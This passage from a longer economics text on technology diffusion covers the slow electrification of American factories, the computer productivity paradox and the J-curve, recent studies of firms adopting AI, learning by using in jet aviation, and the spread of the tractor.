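The 10–90 time is 28 years. In year 20 nobody builds the old type of plant, but two thirds of the industry's capacity is still of that type. If owners scrapped plants after 20 years instead of 30, the 10–90 time would be 22 years. Diffusion is also faster in a growing industry, because more of its plant is recent. If every new plant used the technology from the start, half of capacity would have it after 15 years in an industry of constant size, but after 10 years in one growing by 5 percent a year.

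### Electric motors in American factories

The best-known case of old capital holding back a new technology is the electrification of American factories. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* compiles figures for the power that drove machinery. In the table, direct drive means steam engines, water wheels and other engines connected mechanically to the machines.

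| Year | Direct drive (million horsepower) | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Motors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 1909 | 14.0 | 4.6 | 24.7% |
| 1919 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 53.1% |
| 1929 | 9.3 | 33.8 | 78.4% |
| 1939 | 7.2 | 44.8 | 86.1% |

Between 1899 and 1929 the log-odds of the motors' share rose by 0.142 a year, which implies a 10–90 time of about 31 years. If the ceiling were 90 percent instead of 100, the 10–90 time would be about 28 years.

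Little of the early change came from scrapping direct-drive equipment, as the second column shows. Direct-drive capacity grew by half between 1899 and 1909, even as its share fell, and was almost the same in 1919 as in 1909. Until 1919, motors gained share because factories added so many of them. Direct-drive capacity fell substantially only in the 1920s, when it dropped by a third.

### Line shafts, group drive and unit drive

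Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineers' accounts from the time to explain what factories did with their motors. In a steam-powered factory, a single large engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter countershafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts ran from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and turning the shafting could take a third to three quarters of the engine's power. One breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

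The first factories to electrify put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts. A textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms this way with one motor, and a Maine shoe factory kept the arrangement until 1962. It suited owners whose shafts and belts still worked, because they had to replace only the steam engine.

In the 1890s some firms changed to group drive, in which each of several motors turned a short shaft serving one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady used 43 motors. A factory could stop one department while the others ran, and put its shafts at any angle, which made it easier to bring related operations together. Firms that generated their own electricity from steam typically cut their coal use by 20 to 25 percent.

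Cutting the coal bill by a quarter gave factory owners little reason to scrap a working plant. Energy for driving machinery made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving would have lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without shafts overhead, a manufacturer could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth across the building. Cranes could reach every part of the floor, light came in from above, and workers could control the speed of their machines more precisely. The Government Printing Office in Washington fitted forty more presses into the same building. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

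In 1901, F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that output had often risen 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These estimates came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, and firms that had gained nothing had less reason to report. But they show that engineers understood the main advantage of unit drive two decades before it became common.

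Devine gives several reasons for the delay. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models to unit drive. Cheap power from electric utilities was not widely available until the 1910s. Unit drive also needed much more total motor capacity, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, while machines sharing a motor did not all peak at once. Few manufacturers would write off working equipment early, so unit drive spread mainly through new factories designed around it. Nobody collected statistics on which kind of drive factories used, so Devine inferred the timing from engineering debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of the utilities.

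The extra motor capacity also distorts the adoption curve. Individual motors often had five to seven times the combined horsepower of the shared motor they replaced. Suppose one factory has 100 horsepower of steam and an otherwise identical one has 100 horsepower of motors in group drive. If the second switches to unit drive and replaces its motors with 500 horsepower of individual ones, the motors' share of total horsepower rises from 50 to 83 percent, although the first factory still uses steam. Part of the rise after 1919 therefore reflects the switch to unit drive in factories that already used electricity, and the proportion of machines running on electricity must have risen more slowly.

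### The surge of the 1920s

David argued that these delays explain why electricity did so little for productivity at first. In *Computer And Dynamo* (1989), he compared this with the slow returns from computers and wrote that people in 1900 might have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), David and Wright tried to explain why the gains finally appeared when they did.

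David and Wright measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In American manufacturing it had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, for a total of 76 percent over the decade. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries. A few inventions in particular industries could hardly have had such a broad effect, so they looked for causes that affected nearly all factories.

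Regional utilities' electricity rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17, as larger power stations served wider areas, and a factory no longer needed its own generators. Labour, meanwhile, became more expensive. Immigration from Europe had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, but the war interrupted it and laws passed in the early 1920s restricted it permanently. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to the general price level than ten years earlier.

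Salter's rule explains why higher wages could lead firms to scrap old factories. In the earlier example, the new plant's full cost is 90 cents a unit and the old plant's running cost is 80 cents. Suppose wages account for 30 cents of the new plant's cost and 60 cents of the old one's. If wages rise by a third and machine prices stay the same, both costs reach a dollar a unit, and any larger wage increase makes it worth scrapping the old plant.

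But wages alone cannot explain the surge. If firms had only replaced expensive workers with more machines, output per worker would have risen and output per unit of capital would have fallen. In the figures that Devine reproduces, output per hour of work rose by 72 percent between 1919 and 1929, and output per unit of capital, which had fallen for forty years, rose by 52 percent. David and Wright found that the two tended to rise together across industries, and that capital productivity rose more where electrification had gone further. This fits their account that unit drive saved capital by removing heavy shafting, allowing lighter buildings and keeping machines in use more of the time.

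Factories also used other new methods that decade, including Henry Ford's moving assembly line, automatic handling of materials and continuous chemical processes. David and Wright treat these as part of electrification, since many worked better with electric power. But some did not require it, and a comparison between industries cannot show how much of the surge would have happened without electrification.

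### Rapid gains near hydropower

A simpler explanation for the slow start is that electricity was too expensive in most places to be worth much. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Powering Up Productivity*, using census data on 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940. In a 2024 revision, they conclude that productivity rose immediately where electricity was cheap.

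Water power produced much cheaper electricity than steam, but early transmission lines could not carry it far. Fiszbein and colleagues therefore distinguished counties within 70 kilometres of a large hydroelectric plant from those farther away. They chose this distance because they found no benefit in electricity prices or use beyond it. They also measured how much power each industry used per unit of output in 1890, before electrification, because they assumed cheap electricity would help the heaviest users most.

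The design compares gaps. Suppose productivity grows by 40 percent in power-hungry industries near a hydroelectric plant and by 25 percent in light industries there, a gap of 15 points. Elsewhere the figures are 30 and 26 percent, a gap of 4 points. The estimated effect of cheap electricity is the difference between the gaps, or 11 points. In the regression,

Δ ln y = γHN + industry effect + county effect + error

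where y is output per worker, H is the industry's power use in 1890 and N is 1 near a hydroelectric plant and 0 elsewhere. The county effect removes anything that helped all industries in a place, such as a good harbour. The industry effect removes anything that helped an industry everywhere, such as a new kind of furnace. What remains in γ is the extra growth of power-hungry industries near hydropower.

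By 1900, nearby hydropower had raised output per worker in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use by 4 percent relative to one at the 25th percentile. This advantage grew to about 11 percent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. It did not exist in 1880, before the technology arrived.

The factories also reorganized early. Within ten years the affected industries had more capital per worker, fewer craftsmen, more low-skilled production workers and a wider variety of occupations. By 1895 a tenth of manufacturing patents already mentioned electricity. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the cost of power was a bigger obstacle than the need to reorganize.

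They reconcile this with the slow national gains by repeating the analysis without geography. When they compared industries with high and low power use, pooling all locations, the benefits of electricity did not appear until 1930. Most factories in the industries that used a lot of power were far from cheap hydropower, and including them diluted the gains of the factories close to it. If a quarter of an industry's output came from places with cheap power, an 11 percent gain there would raise the industry's average by less than 3 percent.

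The evidence for gains as early as 1900 is weaker than the evidence for 1920. The map of hydroelectric plants dates from 1912, so some of the plants may have been built after the first gains they are supposed to explain. With a list of the plants that existed in 1900, the estimates became much noisier and showed gains only by 1920. Output per worker is also measured in money, so it can rise when profit margins widen, even if workers make no more goods. The gains came mainly in places where an industry's firms were large, and Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that such firms responded to cheaper power by widening their margins.

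### Mills in North Carolina

Data on individual factories allow a more direct test. The manuscript returns of the manufacturing census for these years no longer exist, but North Carolina published its own annual reports on named factories. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, used these reports to follow 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The proportion using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent, which implies a 10–90 time of about 20 years. This is shorter than the national figure, but the proportion includes mills that also used steam or water.

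Damron compared the change in each mill's productivity after it electrified with the change over the same years in mills that had not switched. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10 percent and total factor productivity by about 9 percent. Comparing each mill with itself controls for lasting advantages such as a good location, but part of the gain could still come from other changes made at the same time, for example if a new manager bought motors and also improved the mill in other ways.

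Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it, but those that combined it with steam or water produced hardly any more per worker. This supports the view that old equipment limited the gains from electricity. This comparison is weaker evidence than the before-and-after one, because better-run mills may have been more likely to electrify completely.

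Old capital also slowed adoption itself. After 1915 new mills overwhelmingly chose electricity, while many established mills kept their existing source of power. Of the 136 mills that entered after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity, and three of those had taken over an existing factory. Mills with steam engines were more likely to switch than mills with water wheels, as Salter's rule predicts, since a water wheel costs very little to run once it is in place. In 1929 purchased electricity supplied 77 percent of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills but only 41 percent in Massachusetts, where the industry was much older.

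Access to power also mattered. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away, but those 30 to 70 kilometres away were not. Five of the 19 late entrants without electricity were in towns where no other mill had it. Damron also suspects that some owners could not raise the money. In 1915 corporations were 26 percentage points more likely than individual owners to have electrified their factories, but the difference shrank to 3 points after he allowed for industry and capital invested. It may therefore have more to do with factory size than with access to finance.

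### Two delays

Expensive power and old equipment explain different parts of the delay. The results near hydropower are hard to reconcile with the idea that manufacturers everywhere needed decades to learn to use motors. Around 1900, many manufacturers had no cheap electricity, so steam was the sensible choice for them regardless of how old their engines were.

High power prices do not explain why an old mill in a town with electricity took longer to electrify than a new one. Fiszbein and colleagues also do not explain the productivity surge of the 1920s. The advantage they measured stopped growing in 1920, just as national productivity began to rise rapidly. Their method could not have detected most of the surge anyway, because the county and industry effects remove gains that were equal across all places or all industries.

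The surge was also far too large to come only from factories switching to motors. The motors' share of capacity rose by 25 percentage points in the 1920s. If every switch had raised total factor productivity by 9 percent, as in the cotton mills, the switches would have added only about 2 percent to manufacturing productivity in a decade when it grew by 76 percent. Yet Damron cites studies that credit electrification with a quarter to a half of that growth. If these estimates are right, most of the effect must have come after the first motor, as factories that already had electricity changed to unit drive and new layouts. Gains may also have been larger in new factories designed for electricity, which a before-and-after comparison leaves out. The role of factory design is the part of David and Wright's account that holds up best, although it has the fewest direct measurements.

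Britain offers a partial test of whether old capital slowed electrification, because it had many old factories but lagged behind the United States in cheap utility power. Most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933, and electrification then advanced so quickly that British manufacturing had roughly caught up with American manufacturing by the end of the 1930s. Old equipment evidently did not prevent a rapid switch once cheap power arrived, though David and Wright add that Britain, as a follower, could copy methods the Americans had already worked out. Productivity did not catch up in the same way. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, three times its rate before 1914 but far below the American rate in the 1920s, even though British wages had also jumped. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to American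 managers' longer experience with high wages and to a better supply of workers with a secondary education in the United States.

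## Computers, reorganization and delayed productivity gains

David compared computers with dynamos because computers, too, seemed to be achieving very little. In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists called this the productivity paradox, and for some years it seemed to get worse. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000) reports that output per hour in American business grew by about 3.1 percent a year between 1950 and 1972, 1.3 percent between 1972 and 1988, and only 0.8 percent between 1988 and 1996.

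### Four explanations

Computers may have added little to growth because there were too few of them. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated their contribution between 1987 and 1993 by multiplying their share of national income by the growth in their quantity. Hardware earned about 0.9 percent of national income and grew by 17 percent a year, while software earned 0.7 percent and grew by 15 percent. Together they added about 0.26 percentage points a year. David thought this was a fair point, but the puzzle was why total factor productivity grew by only 0.11 percent a year between 1988 and 1996, almost 2 points less than in the 1950s and 1960s. That measure already allows for the amount of capital, so a shortage of computers does not explain the slowdown.

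The gains may also have been real but missing from the statistics. A bank that lets customers withdraw cash at midnight gives them a better service, but the national accounts may record no extra output.

A third possibility is that firms' gains from computers came at their rivals' expense. If an insurer uses computers to find and win over its rivals' most profitable customers, it recovers what it spent on the computers, but the country has no more insurance than before.

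David favoured the explanation that the productivity gains from computers were delayed. He thought firms first had to develop new skills, equipment and ways of organizing work, which would take decades and waste some of the money spent on experiments.

### The revival and its end

American productivity growth then recovered for about ten years. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) reports that total factor productivity grew 1.63 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, but only 0.40 percent a year from 2005 to 2017.

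Sichel's argument does not explain the revival or the later slowdown, because both were changes in total factor productivity. For mismeasurement to explain them, it would have had to shrink around 1995 and grow again around 2005. It could conceivably have grown, since many free online services appeared after 2004, but earlier work by Syverson found that such errors were probably too small to account for the slowdown. The revival is also evidence against the idea that firms were only taking customers from one another, at least as a full explanation.

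Delayed gains are the best explanation for the revival in productivity growth, and David had been arguing since 1989 that the gains would come late. The end of the revival does not refute his view, because reorganization raises productivity to a new level and growth slows again once most firms have finished. An extra 1.23 percentage points of growth a year for ten years leaves productivity permanently 13 percent higher.

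However, Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk based on the same research, counted productivity slowdowns after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries, and it is hard to believe that so many countries finished reorganizing at once. The American figures also include computer and chip makers, whose rapid progress did not depend on customers changing how they worked.

### Computers and reorganized work

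Studies of individual firms give better evidence of delay. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, used data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in each firm's computer capital with changes in its productivity, over one year and over longer periods. Computers contributed about as much as they cost over one year, but their contribution was up to five times as large over five to seven years.

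Suppose a firm's computers cost it 1 percent of its output each year, and it buys 10 percent more of them. At a normal return, output would rise by 0.1 percent. After five to seven years, the gain could be as much as 0.5 percent. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms were making other slow and expensive changes alongside the computers, and that the larger gain included the return on those changes. Random errors in the computer data could also produce part of this pattern, because they are larger relative to one year's change than to seven years' change.

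Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, studied the other changes that accompanied computer use. They combined data on computers with a survey of several hundred large American firms about teamwork and employees' say over their own work. Computers, reorganized work and skilled employees tended to go together, and computers were associated with higher productivity where firms had also reorganized. Well-managed firms may do all of these things and be more productive for other reasons, so the survey alone cannot establish what caused the higher productivity.

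If the changes depend on one another, that helps explain why firms wait. Suppose a firm produces 100 units a day. With computers alone it would produce 98, because staff spend time entering data into a system that nobody uses to make decisions. With teams alone it would produce 99, because the teams lack the information they need. With both it would produce 106. A cautious manager who tried one change at a time would reject each of them.

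### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson turned this into an argument about accounting. Their example is a company that wants its customers to order online. Some of its employees stop making goods and instead write software, redesign procedures and teach customers to use the new system. This work creates something valuable, but most of that value is missing from both the company's balance sheet and the national accounts.

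Suppose the company has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. In years 1 and 2, ten of them work on the new system instead. The company gives up 10 units of output for each year of this work, and the resulting know-how adds one unit a year from the next year on, a 10 percent return.

| Year | Units sold | Know-how created (in units) | Total produced | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
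| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 91 | 10 | 101 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 102 | 0 | 102 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 102 | 0 | 102 | 1.02 |

True productivity never changes in this example, but measured productivity falls by 10 percent and later rises to 2 percent above its starting level, tracing a J-shaped curve. In year 1 the workers produce as much as before, but a tenth of their output is know-how, which the measure leaves out. The two extra units from year 3 onward are the return on an investment of 20 units, as they would be if the company had bought a machine.

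For a whole economy, let i be unmeasured investment as a share of output and k the yearly services of the unmeasured capital already in place, also as a share of output. If these grow at rates gᵢ and gₖ, then

measured growth − true growth = k·gₖ − i·gᵢ

where both growth rates are of total factor productivity. The last term is output that the statistics miss, which makes growth look too low. The term before it is an input they miss, which makes growth look too high. Early on, i might be 4 percent and k 2 percent, with both growing by 30 percent a year. Measured growth is then 0.6 points too low. Later, i might be 4.5 percent and no longer growing, while k is 6 percent and grows by 5 percent a year. Measured growth is then 0.3 points too high.

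Large hidden investment does not by itself produce a J-curve in measured productivity. Research and development involves a lot of hidden investment, but American firms have increased their R&D spending steadily for decades. As a result, the underestimate of productivity growth from omitting new hidden investment roughly cancels the overestimate from omitting the capital that earlier investment built.

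The investment in software skills, procedures and training that comes with computers is hard to measure because nobody records it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If investors value a firm at $12 more for each extra dollar of computers it owns, the other $11 presumably reflects this unrecorded investment. An earlier study put the figure at as much as $11.80, with a standard error of about $4. The inference fails if share prices are too high, or if firms that are valuable for other reasons also buy more computers.

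The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that American total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed, once hidden investment related to computers and software is included. The 2018 version put the gap at 22 percent and found that the correction made the slowdown after 2004 larger instead of explaining it, because it raised growth more before 2005 than afterwards.

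### The dip among AI users

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve among American manufacturers, using two sets of Census Bureau data. One is a 2021 survey of factories, which had 170 employees on average. The other follows about 55,000 firms between 2012 and 2017. This was before the arrival of chatbots, and manufacturers mostly used AI for tasks such as inspecting products, forecasting sales and maintaining equipment.

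McElheran and colleagues found that factories with AI use one standard deviation higher had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, after controlling for size, other digital technology and many other characteristics. To isolate the effect of AI itself, they then used differences in whether a lack of AI skills had held a factory back, and estimated a productivity loss of about 44 percent. They apply this estimate only to factories on the margin of adopting AI, and it assumes that AI skills have no other effect on productivity.

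A loss that large is hard to recover. A factory that lost 44 percent of its output for one year would need to produce 4.4 percent more in every later year to earn a 10 percent return on the lost output.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that a factory's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. This makes it less likely that the estimate is smaller simply because struggling factories turn to AI.

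The losses also seem to be more than an accounting error. AI users held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. Older factories lost the most, and about half of their loss was associated with giving up management practices that had worked well. McElheran and colleagues describe one such practice at a car plant, where workers wrote problems on whiteboards so that managers could fix them for everyone on the line. A factory that replaces the whiteboards with an AI system may lose that knowledge before the system can make up for it. Under the accounting above, this disruption counts as an investment only if it brings gains later.

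Some factories apparently recovered from the early losses. Among younger factories, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8 percent growth in employment over four years in which the sector's employment fell by 1.5 percent. But these figures cover only businesses that survived, so they leave out any that failed because of the early losses. The data also do not show when each business adopted AI, so no one has yet observed productivity fall and then rise in the same factories, as the J-curve predicts.

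In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), Yu, Fleming and colleagues studied 510 large companies from 2016 to 2025. They used a language model to score each company's use of AI from 1 (none) to 5 (built into the whole business), based on the passages about AI in its annual reports. They then compared each company with itself as its score changed, adjusting for trends common to all companies.

Outside the technology sector, profit margins followed a J-shaped curve. They were about 2 to 3 percentage points lower at scores of 2 and 3 than at a score of 1, and 12.6 points higher at a score of 5. But only 19 companies outside the technology sector scored 5, and one margin in the data is −854 percent, so a few unusual companies could strongly affect the result. When Yu and colleagues also allowed for each sector's own fluctuations, the early dip was no longer statistically significant, but the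 later gain was. Technology companies showed no dip.

Yu and colleagues measured productivity as revenue per employee, which followed only the first half of the J. Outside the technology sector, it was about 4 percent lower at scores of 2 and 3 and back to its starting level at a score of 5. AI may have raised profits by cutting other costs, such as purchased services, which revenue per employee does not capture. Companies with rising profits may also have been better able to afford AI. Yu and colleagues do not claim to have found a cause.

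### What would count against a J-curve

The theory can explain almost any disappointing result, since it treats falling productivity as a sign of investment and flat productivity as a sign that the returns have not arrived yet. The 2018 calculations still placed software in its productivity dip after more than twenty years, because spending on it kept growing so fast. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, face the same problem with jobs. In data up to early 2026, they found no relation between an industry's exposure to language models and its job gains or losses. Their model of delayed adjustment predicts this, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

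The J-curve can still be tested. In the example, the company needs about ten years to make up the sales it lost, but its yearly productivity should pass the old level as soon as the ten workers return to their jobs. If firms using AI stop increasing their spending on training and redesign, and several years later are still no more productive than similar firms without AI, the J-curve is wrong about them. A fair test would have to follow firms from the date they adopted AI and include those that closed.

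The hidden investment should also be detectable before productivity rises. Firms would have records of staff time spent on training and redesign, and those that spent the most time should have the largest initial drops in productivity and the largest later gains. A firm that lost output without doing any such work would have no reason to expect a later gain.

The method assumes that share prices include the hidden assets, so investors should notice them as well. Yu and colleagues found little evidence that they do. Outside the technology sector, companies with scores of 2 to 4 were worth no more relative to their recorded assets than companies with a score of 1. Technology companies that used AI were worth 13 to 15 percent more, but that advantage disappeared after controlling for trends in the sector. The test is weak, though, because 4 percent of one year's revenue is small next to a large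 company's market value, and investors may have priced in the benefits of AI before a company reported using it.

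## Improvement of a technology while it spreads

A firm can do badly with a new technology because it is still reorganizing, as in the J-curve, or because it bought an early, poor version. Simple diffusion models leave out the second possibility because they assume that an innovation is finished when it goes on sale. Under that assumption, slow adoption needs another explanation. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1972), in *Factors affecting the diffusion of technology*, argued that first versions are usually crude and that most of the gains come from later improvements. The old technology may improve as well, especially once its makers face a rival, which delays the point at which switching becomes profitable.

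Suppose a new machine costs 20 percent more than the old one to do the same job, and its cost falls by 5 percent a year. If the old machine's cost stays the same, the new one becomes cheaper in less than four years. If the old machine's cost also falls, by 3 percent a year, it takes nine years.

Early jet airliners had to compete with piston-engined aircraft that had become much cheaper to run. *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry* (Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley, 1978) compares aircraft by operating cost per seat-mile in constant dollars. The first jet airliner, the British Comet of 1952, was faster than its propeller-driven rivals but cost much more to run per seat. The operating cost of new four-engined piston models fell from 3.22 cents per seat-mile in 1940 to 1.80 cents in 1953. When the Boeing 707 entered service in the late 1950s, the Comet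 had only just matched the piston-engined DC-7C on cost. An airline that kept its propeller aircraft in 1952 may therefore have understood jets and stayed with propellers because they cost less to run. Most of the improvement in piston aircraft came before there were any jet airliners, so competition from jets cannot have caused it.

### Learning by using

Some improvement takes place in the factory. During the Second World War, American aircraft plants needed about 20 percent less labour per airframe each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this learning by doing. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the labour for one airframe to about a tenth of its original level.

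Rosenberg distinguished this from learning by using, in which customers find out things about a product that its maker could not have known. Jet engines are his best example. Airlines at first overhauled them at fixed intervals based on experience with piston engines, and could extend the interval by only 200 hours at a time, after tests on several engines. Jet engines turned out to be much more reliable than piston engines, so airlines eventually gave up compulsory overhauls and took an engine apart only when routine tests showed that it needed work.

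The savings on maintenance were large. Maintenance accounted for about 30 percent of an aircraft's direct operating costs, split about equally between the engines and the airframe. For one widely used engine, the Pratt & Whitney JT3D, maintenance costs rose in the first year because its lubricants could not withstand the heat and parts wore out too quickly. Costs then fell over a decade to about 30 percent of their initial level.

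Learning by using can improve how a product is used, as when an airline learns to overhaul the same engine less often. It can also change the product, through what Thirtle and Ruttan describe as a feedback loop between users and makers. Once airlines repaired engines only when necessary, they could see which parts wore out first, and manufacturers redesigned those parts.

Improvements in one component also made others worth changing. As engines became more powerful and used less fuel, Douglas lengthened its DC-8 airliner and modified the wings. The number of seats rose from 123 to 251, and energy costs per seat-mile fell by more than half. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that lengthening a fuselage is technically dull but economically vital. A count of jets in service would not show this improvement, because the short and long DC-8 would each count as one jet.

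When a technology improves as it spreads, early users make the product better for later ones. In Young's model, by contrast, farmers learn more from each harvest about a seed that stays the same. Improvement is hard to speed up because some faults appear only after years of service, and it slows down if few people buy the early version.

### A ceiling that moves

Improvements lower the threshold for adoption and so can raise the ceiling, the share of potential users who eventually adopt. A logistic curve with a fixed ceiling leaves out this rise. In the table, a technology at first suits 30 percent of potential users, and from year 10 improvements raise that ceiling by 5 percentage points a year. Adoption in each year is the current ceiling multiplied by a logistic curve with a slope of 0.5. The last column continues the curve that fits the first ten years.

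| Year | Ceiling | Users | Forecast from first ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| 10 | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| 12 | 40% | 35% | 26% |
| 16 | 60% | 59% | 29% |
| 20 | 80% | 80% | 30% |

The forecast for year 20 is wrong by 50 points, although the curve fitted the early data perfectly. More observations from the first ten years would not have helped, because they would contain no information about the later improvements.

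A forecaster can instead tie the ceiling to the factors expected to change it. *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models* (Knudson, 1991) compared a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling to one whose ceiling could move, using American data on semi-dwarf wheat, which has short stems and can carry heavier heads of grain without falling over. The moving-ceiling model, which also allowed farmers to give up the wheat, fitted better, but more flexible models usually do. The finding that changes in fertilizer affected the wheat's diffusion is more informative. Heavy fertilizing makes tall wheat fall over, so the value of a short stem depends on developments in the fertilizer industry.

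Moving ceilings are difficult to estimate. Fernandez-Cornejo, Alexander and Goodhue note in *Dynamic Diffusion with Disadoption* that the calculation may fail to reach an answer or may produce a ceiling above 100 percent. They preferred to let the slope vary and work out the ceiling from other evidence. One of the crops they studied was Bt corn, available to farmers from 1996, which is genetically engineered to produce a toxin that kills a pest called the European corn borer. In 1997 about 24 percent of the corn area in the main states was infested badly enough to need treatment. Farmers were also supposed to plant a fifth of their corn with ordinary seed to keep the insects from becoming resistant. Subtracting a fifth from the 24 percent gives a ceiling of about 19 percent.

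Farmers planted Bt corn on 26 percent of the acreage in 1999, then cut back to 19 percent in 2000. Even a ceiling based on counting insects is therefore uncertain, partly because farmers choose their seed before they know how bad the insects will be. The ceiling also applies only to that version of the seed, since a variety that killed a second pest would be worth planting in more places.

### The slow spread of the tractor

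American farmers had about 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Tractors cost roughly as much in real terms in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers bought them much faster in the later period. Many economists concluded that farmers in the 1920s had been too slow to buy them and blamed obstacles such as a shortage of credit.

Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, tried to explain the delay without assuming such obstacles. In their model, farmers can rent any amount of tractor or horse work, so even the smallest farm can use a tractor for an hour. They all know the prices and choose the cheapest combination each year. Only prices, wages, interest rates and the quality of tractors change over time.

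Let T be the amount of work done with tractors and H the amount done with horses, and let c_T and c_H be what a unit of each costs, including the driver's wages. Farmers who minimize their costs then choose

ln(T/H) = constant + σ ln(c_H/c_T)

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily they switch between the two. T/H is the odds that a given piece of work is done with a tractor. If tractor work becomes cheaper relative to horse work at a steady rate λ, the log-odds rise by σλ a year and the result is a logistic curve. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated σ at 5.46. A relative cost that falls by 3 percent a year would then give a slope of 0.16 and a 10–90 time of 27 years, even though every farmer is identical and nobody ever hesitates.

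Manuelli and Seshadri used data on almost all tractor models sold between 1919 and 1955 to separate the price of a tractor from its quality. Their quality index more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the average real price rose only modestly. But most of the fall in the quality-adjusted price came before the mid-1920s, so that fall cannot explain why adoption accelerated after 1940.

Wages fit that timing better. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labour than tractors for the same work, so cheap labour favoured horses. Suppose a unit of horse work costs $100, including $60 in wages, and a unit of tractor work costs $120, including $30 in wages. If wages double, horse work costs $160 and tractor work $150. With σ at 5.46, tractors' share of the work would rise from 20 percent to 49 percent, without any change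 in the tractor itself.

The model's predictions followed the actual number of tractors closely from 1910 to 1960. Manuelli and Seshadri ensured part of this fit by choosing parameters that reproduced the ratios of tractors and horses to output in those two years, and by adjusting general productivity every year so that farm output matched the data. The path between the two dates is a better test, as are farm employment and land prices, which they did not use to set the parameters. For employment and land prices, the correlations between model and data were only respectable, at 0.73 and 0.67. In the model, horses also disappeared much too fast after 1940, perhaps because real farmers kept animals they already owned.

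They then reran the model, holding one influence at a time at its 1910 level. With wages fixed, it predicted about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. With quality fixed, it predicted far too few in every decade, especially after 1940. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that wages were the more important cause. Fixing the price of horses made hardly any difference. The result depends on how easily tractors could replace horses, since a version with an elasticity of substitution of 1 also predicted far too few tractors.

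"Frictionless" is also a slight exaggeration. Manuelli and Seshadri used five-year averages of prices and wages, which they acknowledge partly makes up for leaving out the cost of adjusting. Their model takes improvements in tractors as given, so any obstacle that slowed those improvements would not count as a friction.

A single quality index may also not show which kind of improvement mattered. Gross found in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that tractors at first suited only a narrow range of jobs and crops. They spread rapidly in those uses, but moved into other kinds of farming only after manufacturers made them more versatile. Most early models had wheels at a fixed spacing, which worked in open grain fields but was awkward among rows of growing corn, so a lower price was little help to a farmer who needed to weed between those rows.

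### What the suppliers choose

The tractor study takes prices as given, but manufacturers decide what to charge and how much capacity to build. Thirtle and Ruttan set out a model by Metcalfe in which either buyers or manufacturers can hold up diffusion. Let q be yearly sales and p the price. Demand would eventually reach c − ap, and it grows towards that level at a proportional rate of

β(c − ap − q)

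Manufacturers pay for new capacity out of profits. Their unit cost is h + jq, which rises with output because they bid up the price of inputs. Output therefore grows at

κ(p − h − jq)

where κ is larger if they reinvest more of their profits or can borrow more. The price adjusts to keep the two growth rates equal. Solving for that price gives a logistic curve with

ceiling = (c − ah) / (1 + aj)

10–90 time = 4.39(1/β + a/κ) / (c − ah)

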